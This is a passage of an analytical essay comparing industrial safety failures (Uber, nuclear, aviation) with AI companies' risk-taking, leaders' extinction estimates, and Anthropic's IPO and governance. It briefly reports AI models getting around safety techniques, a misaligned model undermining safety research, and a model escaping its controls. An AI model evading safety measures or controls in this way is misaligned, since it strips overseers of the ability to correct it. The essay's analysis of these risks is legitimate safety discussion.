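That left the operator in the driver's seat, who was streaming a television show on a phone. The NTSB named this distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one so that it could put more cars on the road. It filmed the operators but seldom checked the recordings, even though it had already caught 18 of them breaking its phone rules. Its self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees but no dedicated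 safety manager.

People are very poor at watching a machine that rarely fails, and they get worse as it becomes more reliable. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. A long run of uneventful trips can add to the danger by making the person who is supposed to catch a failure less attentive.

The victim had no connection with the company. Prosecutors charged the operator but not Uber, and Arizona had set almost no safety requirements for such tests. Of the five cases, this one comes closest to an externality, although poor judgment would also explain many of the same decisions.

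### How much founders explain

| Accident | Organisation, with the year it began | Founder in charge? | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger, 1986 | NASA, 1958 | No | 7 crew members |
| Deepwater Horizon, 2010 | BP, 1909 | No | 11 rig workers |
| 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019 | Boeing, 1916 | No | 346 passengers and crew |
| Uber test car, 2018 | Uber, 2009 | No | 1 pedestrian |
| Titan, 2023 | OceanGate, 2009 | Yes | 5, including the founder |

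NASA, BP and Boeing were old organisations run by professional managers, so founders' temperament cannot be the whole cause of such disasters. Uber's co-founder Travis Kalanick resigned as chief executive in June 2017, and the company cut the second operator from its self-driving test cars that autumn, under a hired successor. Kalanick may still have left behind a culture that favoured speed.

The table doesn't clear founders, because it doesn't show how many companies they run safely. But the OceanGate case suggests that a founder's power may matter as much as their boldness. Thiokol's engineers could at least make their case to two sets of managers, while at OceanGate one founder had the final say and could dismiss anyone who disagreed.

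### How nuclear operators got a stake in each other's safety

In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply, and about half of the core melted. Eighteen months earlier, the same type of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there had made the same mistake. Their reactor was running at low power and was not damaged, but the operators at Three Mile Island never learned of the mistake.

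The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island released little radiation but threatened every company that owned a reactor, including the careful ones. By the end of that year, the American nuclear utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. The title of the political scientist Joseph Rees's 1994 book about the institute, *Hostages of Each Other*, refers to this shared risk.

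Roughly every two years, a team that includes engineers from other utilities spends about two weeks at a plant. They watch the staff at work, look for weaknesses and give the plant a grade. The institute keeps the grades from the public, but at a meeting with their peers, chief executives learn how their plants compare. Secrecy makes it easier for staff to admit mistakes to the inspectors. It also prevents outsiders from checking whether the inspectors are too lenient.

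Insurance adds a financial penalty to the embarrassment. The utilities own a mutual insurer that covers damage to their plants. It expects members to belong to the institute and considers the institute's grades when it sets premiums, so the owner of a badly run plant pays more for insurance. The members also pay for one another's accidents. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* notes that insurers elsewhere have sometimes underpriced risks to win customers, or encouraged clients to follow checklists mechanically and hide information. A mutual has less reason to underprice a risk, because its customers would have to cover the loss.

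The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited how much nuclear companies could owe for harm to the public. Congress passed it because private insurers would not cover the worst accidents and companies would not build reactors without cover. Each plant now carries about $500 million of ordinary insurance. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all American power reactors must contribute up to roughly $160 million per reactor, for a total of about $16 billion. A company with 20 reactors could owe about $3.2 billion for a meltdown at another company's plant.

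The act therefore gives every owner a reason to worry about the worst plant in the country. But it also works like limited liability. If a meltdown caused $300 billion of harm, the owners together would pay for about 5% of it, and Congress would have to decide what to do about the rest.

Peer pressure worked best when a regulator backed it. In the 1980s the institute repeatedly warned the owner of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania about how the plant was run, with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission found that operators had been sleeping on duty and shut the plant down. The institute then sent the owner's board a scathing assessment, and the company's top executives left.

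Emergency shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by 2000, and no American power reactor has melted down since Three Mile Island. It's hard to say how much the institute contributed, because every utility joined at once, leaving no comparison group, and the regulator tightened its rules in the same years. Hausman found that later sales of reactors to profit-seeking owners may also have helped.

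The system has missed serious dangers. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant discovered that leaking acid had eaten through the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a steel lining about a centimetre thick to hold back the pressure. The regulator had considered ordering the plant to shut for an inspection by the end of 2001, but the owner asked for more time and the regulator let the reactor run until February 2002.

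### How aviation learned from near misses

In the autumn of 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, misunderstood their instructions, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people aboard.

The FAA responded by inviting pilots to report their own errors, but few pilots want to report mistakes to the agency that can take away their licence. NASA took over collecting the reports in 1976. Its staff remove identifying details, then warn the industry about dangers that come up repeatedly. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, though the protection does not cover crimes or accidents. People in aviation have sent in more than two million reports.

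The system collects reports of near misses from thousands of crews, and specialists study them to find what nearly went wrong. NASA was running it during the same years that its own managers were treating damaged O-rings as a sign of safety, so knowing how to learn from near misses is evidently not enough to prevent a disaster.

In 1997, airlines, manufacturers, unions and the government began to study such data together. By their own count, the risk of dying on an American commercial flight fell by 83% over the next decade. Better warning equipment and training contributed to that improvement, and nobody knows how many crashes the reports alone prevented.

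Collecting reports also does not help unless somebody acts on them. In January 2025 an army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Reagan airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators found records of 85 very close encounters between helicopters and airliners there in just over three years before the crash.

### Whether careful organisations can prevent disasters

The sociologist Charles Perrow studied Three Mile Island and concluded that some accidents are unavoidable. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that the danger is greatest in systems that have both interactive complexity, meaning that their parts interact in ways nobody can fully foresee, and tight coupling, meaning that trouble spreads too fast for anyone to step in. He thought several small faults in such a system would sooner or later combine into a disaster, even if everyone involved was competent and careful.

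Adding safety devices may not help, because each one is another part that can fail. In 1966 a reactor near Detroit partly melted after a metal plate that its designers had added for safety broke loose and blocked the coolant. Perrow also thought that no organisation running such systems could both let people on the spot improvise, as unforeseen problems require, and keep strict central control, as fast-moving ones require. He recommended abandoning nuclear power and nuclear weapons.

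Researchers at Berkeley replied by studying what they called high-reliability organisations, which had very few accidents in dangerous work, including aircraft carriers and air traffic control. On a carrier, officers give the orders in routine operations, but in an emergency authority moves to whoever knows most about the problem, and even a junior sailor can stop a landing. The carriers seemed to be doing what Perrow had thought impossible. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada uses this research to describe what OceanGate lacked, because OceanGate's experts lost influence when they raised concerns.

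Scott Sagan, a political scientist, compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the record of American nuclear weapons. No weapon had ever gone off by accident, which seemed to support the high-reliability school, but the archives held many close calls. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Minnesota shot at a bear climbing a fence, mistaking it for an intruder. A wrongly wired alarm at a base in Wisconsin then sent pilots running to fighters armed with nuclear weapons. Sagan had expected to find more support for the high-reliability school, but concluded that Perrow's theory fitted the evidence better.

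It is hard to tell from the evidence which side is right, because a good safety record fits both views. Perrow would say an organisation that has never had a disaster has been lucky so far, while his opponents would study it as a model.

If Perrow's theory applies to advanced AI, a company could give the danger its full weight in every design decision and still cause a catastrophe, so a disaster would not by itself prove carelessness. The question would be whether the company should have built the system at all, knowing that some risk would remain. But the theory doesn't excuse the managers in most of the famous cases. Perrow did not consider Challenger a normal accident, for example, because engineers had recognised the danger and managers overruled them.

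### Hindsight and the selection of cases

Investigators study projects that ended badly, but almost any large project produces warnings. Suppose 1,000 projects include five disasters, and engineers gave a serious warning before all five but also in 300 of the projects that turned out fine. An investigator who looked only at the disasters would find an ignored warning every time. Yet only 1.6% of the projects with warnings would have ended in disaster, and stopping them all would have halted 61 projects for each disaster prevented.

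Stopping them all might still be right, if the disasters were bad enough. But an ignored warning doesn't prove that a manager gave the danger too little weight, because that depends on how common such warnings were and what the manager would have had to give up to heed them. Knowing the outcome also makes the danger look more obvious than it was, much as Dillon and Tinsley's participants judged the same decisions differently after a failure.

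Evidence from before the accident is less prone to this problem. Thiokol's engineers objected before the launch, the FAA made its forecast before the second crash, and OceanGate's director described the flaws in the first hull more than five years before Titan's last dive. But investigators chose which of thousands of documents to quote, and the committee that investigated Boeing was a political body.

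### Conditions that AI companies may not share

Nuclear operators and airlines improved after accidents that were terrible or frightening but left people able to learn from them. An AI catastrophe on the largest scale would not leave people that chance. They could learn from smaller AI incidents instead, if these had causes similar to those of a large catastrophe. Three Mile Island is an encouraging example because it transformed the nuclear industry without killing anyone in the immediate aftermath.

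Nuclear and aviation engineers also understand quite well how their machines behave. They can heat a fuel rod until it melts or bend a wing until it breaks, and the next one off the production line will behave in much the same way. AI developers learn less about a new model from tests of its predecessor.

Another difference is that AI companies compete for the same customers and guard their methods closely. In 1979 most American utilities had a monopoly in their own area. They could pass the cost of safety on to their customers, and they risked little by showing their weaknesses to an engineer from another state. Airlines are a more hopeful precedent, since they compete fiercely on fares and still share their near misses. But an airline gives away little when it describes a confusing approach to an airport, whereas an AI company that explained exactly how a model had escaped its controls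 might have to reveal how it built the model.

Aviation and nuclear power both had regulators that could ground a plane or close a plant, though the regulators sometimes gave in to the companies they oversaw, as the FAA did with Boeing and the nuclear regulator did at Davis-Besse. Peer review among AI companies would start without the threat of a shutdown. The owner of the Peach Bottom nuclear plant ignored its peers for years before the government shut down the reactors.

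## What leaders of AI companies say about the risks they take

Several leaders of AI companies have given odds of disaster in interviews, whereas the public learned what NASA's managers thought of the Shuttle's chances only after Challenger broke up. Journalists often quote the AI leaders' odds together, although some refer to human extinction and others to disasters that most people might survive.

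### The estimates and what they cover

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, has collected many of the leaders' statements. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, quotes others. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) gives the exact wording of the best-known estimate, which comes from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

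| Speaker | Date | Estimate | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg, co-founder of Google DeepMind | 2011 | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" | Human extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI | *Making Sense of the Death Race* |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 2023 | 10% to 25% | Something going "catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" | *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* |
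| Elon Musk, xAI | 2024 | 10% to 20% | AI "goes bad" | Future of Life Institute |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 2025 | 25% | Things going "really, really badly" | Axios |
| Evan Hubinger, head of alignment science at Anthropic | 2026 | Over 10% | Human extinction within ten years | Axios |

Only Legg and Hubinger were clearly estimating the chance of extinction. Amodei's 2023 figure combined the risk of an AI model going wrong with the risk of people, organisations or countries misusing one, and either kind of disaster could leave most people alive. Musk's wording leaves it unclear whether he meant extinction. Axios nevertheless presented Musk's and Amodei's figures as echoing Hubinger's position.

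Other leaders have described the danger in words rather than numbers. Sam Altman said in 2015, the year he co-founded OpenAI, that AI would "probably, most likely, sort of lead to the end of the world". By 2025 he expected that living through the arrival of superintelligence would feel "impressive but manageable". Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in 2023 that the world must take AI's risks as seriously as climate change. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, said in 2025 that the biggest risk could be missing out.

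Mark Zuckerberg of Meta in 2024 called deception by AI one of the "longer-term theoretical risks", and worried more about an untrustworthy government or company having the strongest AI. Microsoft's Satya Nadella told WIRED in 2023 that he was not at all worried about human-level AI arriving, or arriving fast. But their companies take some catastrophes seriously. The heads of AI at both joined Altman, Amodei and Hassabis in signing a letter about AI-derived bioweapons, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*.

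If these companies give too little weight to catastrophe, their reasons may differ. Zuckerberg and Nadella may have underestimated the risk of losing control of AI, but that explanation fits Amodei and Musk much less well.

### The dispute over Hubinger's post

Hubinger gave his estimate in September 2026, in reply to Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. Coxon had written that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade". Hubinger agreed that AI could kill all humans, but his figure of more than 10% was for "the next decade", which runs to 2036. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted him correctly but then gave the deadline as 2030.

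Hubinger also called the risk from existing models "low", Nairobi Law Monthly reported, but he worried about future AI that might improve itself. According to Fortune (2026), he added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (making it reliably do what people want) and was not clearly on track to find one.

The computer scientist Cal Newport responded with the essay *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Pentagon rejected the warning while many AI researchers supported it. Hall reported in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* that security experts wanted tighter oversight rather than panic.

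People at Anthropic's rivals expressed views similar to Hubinger's. Neel Nanda, a Google DeepMind researcher, put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Paul Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board, saw a "meaningful risk" of permanently losing control of AI very soon, as Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*.

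### Estimates from outside the companies

Four recent surveys asked other people about similar risks. They differ in whom they asked and in what counted as a disaster.

| Who answered | Outcome | Deadline | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 272 experts on AI risks, published 2026 | Catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities | 2030 | Over 20%, or 12% with practical precautions |
| AI researchers, 2023 (1,321 answers) | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None stated | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
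| AI researchers, 2024 (1,580 in the survey) | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None stated | More than half said at least 10% |
| 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and existential risk, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |

Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland ran the first survey. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, they defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or a civilisation-scale harm such as the collapse of democratic norms. Hurricane Katrina did enough damage in 2005 to meet that definition, so the panel's 12% is not comparable with Hubinger's 10%. The panel included academics, policymakers, staff of government AI safety institutes and risk managers from large companies. Many of them study or manage AI risks for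 a living, which may make them better informed but also more worried than other experts.

The surveys covered AI researchers who had published at leading conferences, whether or not they worked on safety. The 2023 results in the table come from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) and use one of several versions of the question. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) found that between 38% and 51% of researchers said at least 10% in 2023, depending on the wording. The 2024 result, from Alexander (2026), *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, may therefore be less of a rise than it looks.

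Critics think that asking researchers directly for a probability of extinction exaggerates the danger, an objection raised in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that a University College London team instead asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most about AI, and found that they were not fixated on extinction. The results of the two kinds of survey are compatible, because someone can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about disinformation, which is already here.

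The 59 leaders in AI safety were the most pessimistic, as one would expect of people invited to a small meeting on existential risk. People who think the danger is negligible also rarely make a career in AI safety.

The leaders who give numbers are not obviously more optimistic than most AI researchers. Hubinger's estimate of the chance of extinction alone within ten years was higher than the typical researcher's estimate in 2023 of the chance of extinction or disempowerment at any time. It would therefore be hard to argue from public estimates that Anthropic's leading people have failed to notice the danger. They could still be wrong about how much Anthropic can do to reduce it.

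### "Others will build it anyway"

Musk warned about AI for years before founding xAI. In June 2025 he said that AI was "happening whether I do it or not", and that he would rather be a participant than a spectator. Amodei made a more political version of the argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), where he wrote that not building AI would either deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers.

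This argument would fail if rivals were willing to stop too, or if they could not get far without the leading company's ideas and competition. It also requires the company's own effect on the danger to be very close to zero, because even a small effect would matter. If one company's departure lowered the chance of extinction from 20% to 19.5%, it would save 40 million lives on average.

The leaders' statements make rival companies look less determined to race. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) reports that at Davos in January 2026, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both favoured slower development but doubted that an international agreement was feasible. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) notes that Altman and Musk responded favourably when Amodei called for a slowdown in September. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no laboratory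 had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer" (quoted in Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

If four leading American developers would all prefer to go slower, the main obstacles are trust, competition law and developers outside the group. Some of those outside developers may be persuadable. According to the Future of Life Institute, the chief executive of Z.ai, a Chinese developer, signed a statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public supports it. Signing a statement is easy, though, and a verified agreement that the companies kept would be much better evidence that they are willing to slow down.

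Musk has also given a reason unrelated to rivals. He thought AI would most likely be good for humanity, but said that if it wasn't, "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen". Taken literally, this is an unusually direct statement of high risk tolerance. His reason also applies only to him, although everyone bears the risk.

### "A careful company lowers the risk"

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that the danger of AI depends on how people build it and that the right choices can make the danger very small. He rejects the comparison of AI development to a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. In his view, Anthropic can therefore reduce the total risk by developing safety methods that other companies adopt, which he calls a "race to the top".

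Amodei gives recruitment as one example. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He reports that once a few candidates have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This may work well for inexpensive practices that recruits care about, but it is much weaker evidence that a rival would copy an expensive one, such as delaying a profitable model for three months.

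Amodei acknowledges that leading the industry also speeds it up, which could cancel the benefit of rivals copying Anthropic's safety methods. His argument depends partly on expected value and partly on how rivals behave. Evidence that other companies drop safety practices that become expensive, or that Anthropic's releases made them hurry, would weaken it.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei asserts that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job, instead of arguing for it. Amodei does write that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that safe AI was impossible, but that promise doesn't include a probability at which the company would stop. A company could keep such a promise and still continue when it thought safe AI quite unlikely.

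### Benefits and the cost of delay

Amodei argues that delaying AI would lead to deaths as well as financial losses, because he thinks it could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. He writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that he survived a cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago.

The arguments from AI's benefits and from the harm of delay both rest on expected value, and they apply even if a company has no rivals. In Jones's model, longer lives can justify a much larger risk than greater wealth can. But the case for taking that risk weakens if slower development or more specialised AI could produce the same cures.

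In the 2023 interview, Amodei pointed out that his estimate left a 75% to 90% chance of AI being developed and everything going fine. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this a failure to grasp the size of the loss. They note that engineers usually design bridges to have less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over 50 years. A 10% risk is 10,000 times higher. The comparison is a little unfair because AI could bring benefits that a bridge can't, such as curing cancer, but an AI catastrophe could also threaten civilisation, which most bridge failures do not.

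The net harm from delaying AI depends on what people do with the time. If AI medicine would prevent a third of all deaths, a year's delay would result in 20 million more deaths. But if safety work during that year cut the risk of extinction from 10% to 9%, it would save four times as many lives on average.

Amodei now favours some delay. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of advanced AI. In September 2026 he wrote that an extra year or two spent on alignment could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong". If he is right, concern for people dying now supports a slowdown, at least by the numbers above. It would support speed if a year of research achieved almost nothing.

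The people exposed to the risk may also weigh it differently. Most of the national security experts surveyed in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate in exchange for global AI leadership. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports another recent survey, in which more than half of the AI researchers wanted to slow or stop frontier development. Both results make it harder for a company to assume that others would accept the same risk, though neither proves that the benefits are too small.

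### What a high estimate reveals about its author

A chief executive who publicly puts the chance of AI going terribly wrong at 25% has at least considered the danger, so simple ignorance is a less likely explanation for continuing to build it. Overconfidence is still a possible explanation, because someone can believe AI is very dangerous and still overestimate their own ability to manage it.

If, as Amodei argues, the risk depends on the choices of the people building AI, then his 25% is partly a forecast of how those people will behave, including at Anthropic. A useful test would be to ask each leader for the probability that their own company will cause a catastrophe and the probability that a competitor of similar ability will. If each leader considered their own company the safest, they could not all be right, as in Tan's race model.

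Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI leaders to a contractor who has never built a bridge and promises at most a 20% chance of running into trouble. They suspect that such numbers come from people who can't deny the danger but don't want to alarm anyone. They also suggest a selection effect, noting that some people in 2015 already thought aligning superintelligence might be as difficult as launching a rocket, and that none of them founded OpenAI. They don't think the people in charge are especially reckless, but they consider ordinary optimism more dangerous in AI than elsewhere because the consequences of failure are so much worse.

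Yudkowsky and Soares also guess that some leaders don't fully believe their own warnings. After his 2015 remark about the end of the world, Altman said there would be great companies in the meantime, which would be an odd thing to say if he really expected his friends to die. Their guess resembles Dillon and Tinsley's finding that people can feel safer without lowering their estimate of the danger. But a joke at a public event is weak evidence of what anyone believes.

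The leaders have a decent record of predicting how capable AI will become. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic, while most other people had expected too little. Advances that leaders predicted in six months tended to take six to 18. This is some reason to listen when they say that dangerous AI may arrive soon. It is much weaker evidence that they can control such AI, because they have never been able to check a forecast about superintelligence against the result.

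Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks and has himself put the odds at 10% to 20%, says anyone who makes such an estimate is "just giving you their gut feeling", as quoted in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*. The difference between Musk's 20% and Amodei's 25% therefore means almost nothing. It matters more that both are far above the risk most industries would accept for a disaster of that size.

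### The charge that warnings are marketing

Hubinger's post appeared weeks before Anthropic sold shares to the public, and many people thought it was either a blunder or an advertisement. Warning that AI might kill everyone also advertises its power to customers, as Serazio (2026) argued in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*. Karpf is willing to accept that Amodei's concern is genuine, but points out that Amodei called for a slowdown while Anthropic was ahead and preparing its share sale. Rules that slow every company down could help the leading one stay ahead.

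Alexander replies that people with nothing to sell are just as worried. Most researchers in the 2024 survey were academics without a company affiliation, and 72% of the sample wanted safety research to have higher priority. He also points out that Amodei was discussing the danger of superintelligence in 2013, before entering the technology industry. Coxon said his warning was "not a marketing stunt", and he probably gave up millions of dollars in shares by leaving.

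Some technology leaders have played down the dangers of AI, which suggests that fear is not such good advertising. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, called the idea of an AI overlord overhyped in 2018, and Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips used to train AI, compared AI to a microwave oven in 2023. Altman became more cheerful as OpenAI grew. In 2023 he asked the US Senate for federal licensing of AI, but two years later he told Congress that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership.

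Alexander goes too far in concluding that the marketing stories are all clearly false. He has strong evidence that Amodei's fear predates any product. His evidence is weaker for Altman, since Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that in 2015 talk of the end of the world could already attract tens of millions of dollars from worried donors. A sincere belief can also be good for business, and sincerity does not explain why a company publicises it when it does. The risk disclosures companies must give investors are harder to dismiss as advertising, because misleading ones can lead to lawsuits.

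The charge that leaders exaggerate the danger to sell AI would also partly excuse them, because it implies that they privately think the danger is smaller and are not knowingly taking a 25% risk with other people's lives. But Coxon claims in a post, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), that many executives and senior researchers choose careful words for the press and are more frightened in private.

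## Who controls AI companies and who would bear the losses

In October 2026 Anthropic had to put its warnings into a legal document, the prospectus for its public share sale. The prospectus also lists the votes, board seats and shares that its leaders hold, so it is evidence of what they stand to gain or lose by taking a risk.

### Anthropic's warning to investors

Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* that about 94 of the roughly 300 pages in Anthropic's prospectus deal with risks. Anthropic warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledges that the concern exists "within our organization". Its models write a large and growing share of its code and do more and more of its research, including safety research, so a model with the wrong goals could undermine that work. The models have also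 become better at getting around some safety techniques. Anthropic says its ability to measure how well they are aligned "may decline as a result".

These admissions are specific and could hurt the company, which supports reading the warnings as candour. Anthropic even tells investors that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation" (Chakravorti, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*).

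These warnings also protect Anthropic legally, because a shareholder who bought after reading one can hardly claim later that the company hid the danger. The protection doesn't depend on whether executives believe the warning, so any company has a reason to list every risk its lawyers can identify.

Chakravorti objects that the filing presents the harms only as possible costs to Anthropic, and proposes a second document that would account for the harm to everyone else. A prospectus is written for investors, so the objection is partly to the type of document, but no other document does what Chakravorti proposes. Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, requires the company to report periodically on how it has served the people its conduct affects, and Chakravorti finds that its disclosures so far describe effort more than results.

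Zvi Mowshowitz makes nearly the opposite complaint in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), where he argues that Anthropic plays down the danger to sound like a normal company and mentions existential risk only briefly. By his reading, the core of Anthropic's business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this and doesn't intend to slow down alone. Such a filing could come either from a company that gives catastrophe too little weight or from one that takes the danger seriously but believes its rivals would go ahead anyway.

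Investors bought the shares despite the warnings. Trading began on the Nasdaq on 19 November, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026). The shares closed that day at just over $97, 17% above the offer price, according to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026). An investor who expected extinction would gain nothing by selling, since the money would be worthless too, so the price is no evidence that investors think extinction unlikely.

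### Who controls Anthropic

The public can buy Anthropic's Class A shares, which carry one vote each but together never hold more than 49.9% of the votes. A single Class F share carries the other 50.1%, and seven of the founders hold it through a jointly owned company. An eighth co-founder, Ben Mann, is not in the group (Dina, 2026, *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*). The founders had no extra votes before the listing.

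If a majority of the seven can't agree, their share votes in the same proportions as the public's shares. The share disappears once fewer than three of them have remained in the group for 90 days, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

The founders do not choose most of the board, however. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can appoint and remove four of the seven directors, and its trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company. In October 2026 the trustees were a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a Harvard physicist and Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve. Mowshowitz thinks they look like a body for good governance rather than AI safety.

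*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that, in the filing, Anthropic denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. Their power is indirect, since they can only choose directors, advise, and replace directors who disappoint them. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), found that one of the trust's four board seats was vacant in early October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, with the chief executive, Dario Amodei, entitled to break a tie.

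Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees receive Class E shares, which have no financial value and carry votes only on limited matters. Before the filing, the full extent of the trust's powers was hard to check because its governing agreement was not public, as loops complained. If Mowshowitz is right, people with a great deal of Anthropic stock can override trustees who have none. Many of those employees may care more about safety than about the share price, but the trust exists for cases where they put the share price first.

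It is also unclear who would decide whether to release a powerful but dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker (2026), for *As Anthropic Goes Public*, that he had seen no explicit requirement to leave such a decision to the board. The board has a safety and risk committee, which had two members in October, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*

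Founder control could make Anthropic safer or more dangerous. It protects the company from investors who want faster profits, and the research on private-equity buyouts gave some reason to think that such pressure harms safety. But it also leaves decisions to founders, who may be too bold or overconfident. The seven founders need a majority, so they can at least check one another, whereas nobody could check Stockton Rush at OceanGate. However, they share a history and much the same view of AI.

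### What a public benefit corporation must do

Anthropic's directors must balance the interests of shareholders, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and the company's public purpose. They may therefore give up profit for safety without breaching their duty to shareholders.

The law does much less to force them to. Under Delaware's statute, directors meet the duty if their decision is informed and disinterested and a person of ordinary, sound judgment could have approved it. Only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty, and at a listed company they need at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At $97 a share, $2 million worth is about 20,600 shares. Someone injured by an Anthropic model could sue for the injury, but not over the company's failure to weigh the public's interests.

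### What founders and employees own

Each of the seven founders holds about 240 million ordinary shares, according to Lichtenberg. Each holding was worth about $23 billion at the first day's closing price. Together the founders have just over half of the votes, but they own only roughly a tenth of the company and would bear about that share of the shareholders' losses.

A founder's possible loss is tiny compared with the harm to outsiders. If a disaster did $5 trillion of damage and made the shares worthless, the seven would together lose about $163 billion, or 3% of the damage.

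The founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which would leave each with about $4.7 billion at the same price. The pledge makes greed a less convincing explanation for taking risks, but it does not necessarily make a founder more cautious, because a donor may be as neutral about risk as Sam Bankman-Fried claimed to be.

Staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading, according to *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026). Employees who sell early keep the money even if a disaster later ruins the company, as the executives of Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers did when their banks collapsed.

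OpenAI's Sam Altman is an unusual case. He told the US Senate in 2023 that he owned no shares in the company, and he received none when it restructured in 2025. Stock options and limited liability therefore can't explain much of his behaviour, unless he expected to receive shares later. Other possible motives are power, fame, competition and a belief in the technology, which filings wouldn't reveal.

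### Control at the other companies

| Company | Who can choose most of the directors | Legal duty beyond ordinary company law |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Balance profit with its public purpose and the interests of people it affects |
| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit | The same kind of balance, but only the mission counts on safety questions |
| xAI, through SpaceX | Elon Musk | None |
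| Google, through Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin | None |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | None |
| Microsoft | Shareholders in general | None |

On paper, OpenAI has the strictest arrangement. It turned its business into a public benefit corporation in October 2025, and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation can appoint and remove every director. Stokel-Walker reports that the foundation's safety committee can stop a model's release even if it meets the company's own safety thresholds. Delaware's attorney general also obtained a condition that directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security questions.

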